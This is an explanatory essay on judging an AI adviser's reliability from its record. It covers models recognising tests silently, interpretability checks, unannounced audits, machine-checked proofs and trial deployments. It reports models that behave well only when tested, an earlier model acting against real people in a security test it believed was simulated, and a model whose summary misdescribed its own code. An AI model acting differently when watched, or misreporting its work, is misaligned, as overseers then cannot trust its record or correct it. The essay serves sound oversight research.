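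A model's written answers are also a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with publicly available weights. They could distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts using the models' internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal signal was almost uncorrelated with what the model wrote. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness and found that they barely agreed. So Mythos 5.2 may have recognised the test in some of the 4% of cases where it did not raise the possibility of being tested.

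We lack a figure for how often a model suspects a test during real work. If Mythos 5.2 suspects one as often in real work as in tests, and responds in the same way, test cases and real cases are exchangeable in this respect and the record is a fair guide. Models do mistake real situations for tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which an earlier version acted against real people during a security test. They found that in re-runs it often reasoned that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

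### Evidence from outside recognised tests

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often talked about being tested. An overseer who still has to make a decision can look for other evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes audits before release from monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Monitoring and investigations draw on real work.

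Results from real use are direct evidence of how often a model's advice fails, but they count only the failures that someone notices. After 1,000 uses with no known failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% if staff would notice every failure and 3% if they would notice one in ten. The share they notice can fall when a new version arrives. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Ordinary use may also never include the rare, high-stakes situation where a failure would matter most.

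Checks on a model's internal workings can distinguish between models that behave alike. Suppose such a check flags 80% of models that behave well only when tested, and 20% of reliable ones. If it doesn't flag a model, the overseer's suspicion that the model behaves well only when tested falls from 10% to 2.7%. This is a larger drop than the overseer would get from 100 clean tests if the model failed to recognise 4% of them as tests. But researchers can measure the 80% only on models they know to have the fault, and most of those are models they trained to have it, like Santos-Grueiro's. The check's own validation record is therefore thin, and the cases in it may not resemble a fault that arose by accident.

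The third source is an unannounced audit. A company can mix past tasks with known outcomes into a model's daily work, in the same format and with the same tools as new ones. This raises the share of tests the model doesn't recognise, which the table showed helps far more than adding tests of the usual kind. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* similarly recommends rewriting tests in the style of real requests and varying their templates. These audits suit routine work best, since a company rarely has a stock of past emergencies with known right answers.

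An outside audit adds less than it seems to if the auditor depends on the developer's evidence, because it can catch bad reasoning but does not add new cases to the record. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review for METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change. The reviewers expect better terms in future.

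### Advice that can be checked directly

Some advice needs no discount because the overseer can check it without relying on the adviser. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

If Lean accepts a proof, we can rely on it even if the model that wrote it has no record of proving theorems. The proof is valid whatever led the model to produce it, so it doesn't matter whether the model treated the task as a test.

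Bayes' rule shows how a check takes over from a record. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, judging from its record alone, and e the chance that a wrong answer would pass the check. If right answers always pass, then:

chance that a passing answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p) × e)

| Chance that a wrong answer passes | If the record suggests 10% | If the record suggests 46% | If the record suggests 90% |
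|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 36% | 81% | 98% |
| 100% (no check) | 10% | 46% | 90% |

The model's record doesn't matter when its answers are checked as strictly as Lean checks proofs, but it still matters a great deal when the check, such as a quick read by a busy expert, accepts a fifth of wrong answers.

Most software checks are only partly reliable, and they become weaker when a model can try repeatedly. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing a set of tests, the chance that at least one of 100 different wrong programs passes is about 63%. A company that sees only the program that passed doesn't know how many others failed. peralice found a related problem in some of Fable 5.2's work: the model's description of its solution did not match the numbers in its code. Staff would have to read the code,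 not just the model's summary, to catch this.

A model that does well on questions with checkable answers may do much worse on open-ended ones, so an overseer should not adjust an estimate of its skill at business strategy towards its record on mathematics. The temptation to do so is strong because checkable tasks are easy to grade and so dominate published results. They can easily make up a larger share of a model's record than of the questions people ask it.

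Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on research problems. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and at computation but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It tended to overrate small variations on existing work. On one of the problems, 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without it. But graders have so far given no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the participants' enthusiasm was a poor measure of how good their plans were.

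An overseer can take less of a model's advice on trust by checking the facts behind it. If a model recommends a supplier, staff can confirm the prices, delivery times and documents it cites. They then need to discount only the model's judgement that those facts matter more than others. Confirming the facts provides little support for that judgement, since a model that is excellent at finding facts can still be poor at weighing them.

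### A strong record on simulated patients

Medical diagnosis lies between these extremes, because the right answer often becomes known later. Suppose an AI system and a group of physicians each work through 50 simulated cases, typical of a hospital's patients, by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI diagnoses 80% of the cases correctly and the physicians 50%.

Even with only 50 cases, a 30-point lead is more than three standard errors, so luck can't plausibly explain it.

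The remaining reason to discount the AI's results is that they come from simulated cases. A simulated case contains only the facts that someone wrote down, whereas a real patient may leave out a symptom or have nothing that fits a diagnosis. Testing more simulated cases would not show how much this matters. The AI's accuracy would have to fall by 30 percentage points to reach the physicians' 50%, but the physicians might also do better in a real clinic, where they can examine the patient and consult colleagues. A hospital that trusted these results enough to act on them could run the system alongside its doctors for a few months, recording both diagnoses before either was shared. Results from real patients would soon replace the simulated record, since 100 real cases measure the system's accuracy to within about 8 percentage points.

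### The argument for relying on AI sooner

Waiting for a longer validation record can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose a company's technicians identify the cause of a machine fault at the first attempt half of the time. The company thinks there is a 70% chance that an AI adviser would be right 75% of the time, and a 30% chance that it would be right only 40% of the time. The adviser's expected accuracy is therefore 64.5%. If the company handles 1,000 faults in six months and waits that long before using the adviser, it can expect about 145 fewer correct diagnoses than if it had started immediately.

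A trial would lose far fewer correct diagnoses. If the company follows the AI on the next 50 faults and the AI is the weak kind, it loses about five correct diagnoses. By then the AI will have been right about 20 times if it is weak and about 37 times if it is not, so the company can easily tell which kind it has. It could also run the 50 cases without acting on the AI's answers, which would lose only about seven correct diagnoses on average. Either way, most of the loss comes from delay.

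Frontier AI models are replaced quickly. If a thorough evaluation takes six months and a model is replaced after three, an overseer who insists on a complete evaluation will never use a current model. Human advice may have a thin record too, since few companies have checked how often their managers' recommendations turned out well. The relevant comparison is between the AI's accuracy and that of whoever would otherwise decide.

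It is reasonable to use an adviser that often fails if its failures are easy to see and correct. OpenAI's researchers seem to rely on agents on this basis. Agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, yet in a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep them, as EconoTimes reports. The researchers work for the company that makes the agents, which may bias their answers.

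The argument depends on those conditions. In the machine-fault example, a wrong diagnosis wastes one repair, staff learn the outcome the same day, and one error doesn't cause the next. A decision to close a factory or change a drug's dose for every patient has none of these features. A short trial made up only of small cases also can't rule out that a model that does well on them will fail on large ones. For large decisions, the company can still ask for the model's advice right away, as long as it acts only on reasons its staff have confirmed independently.
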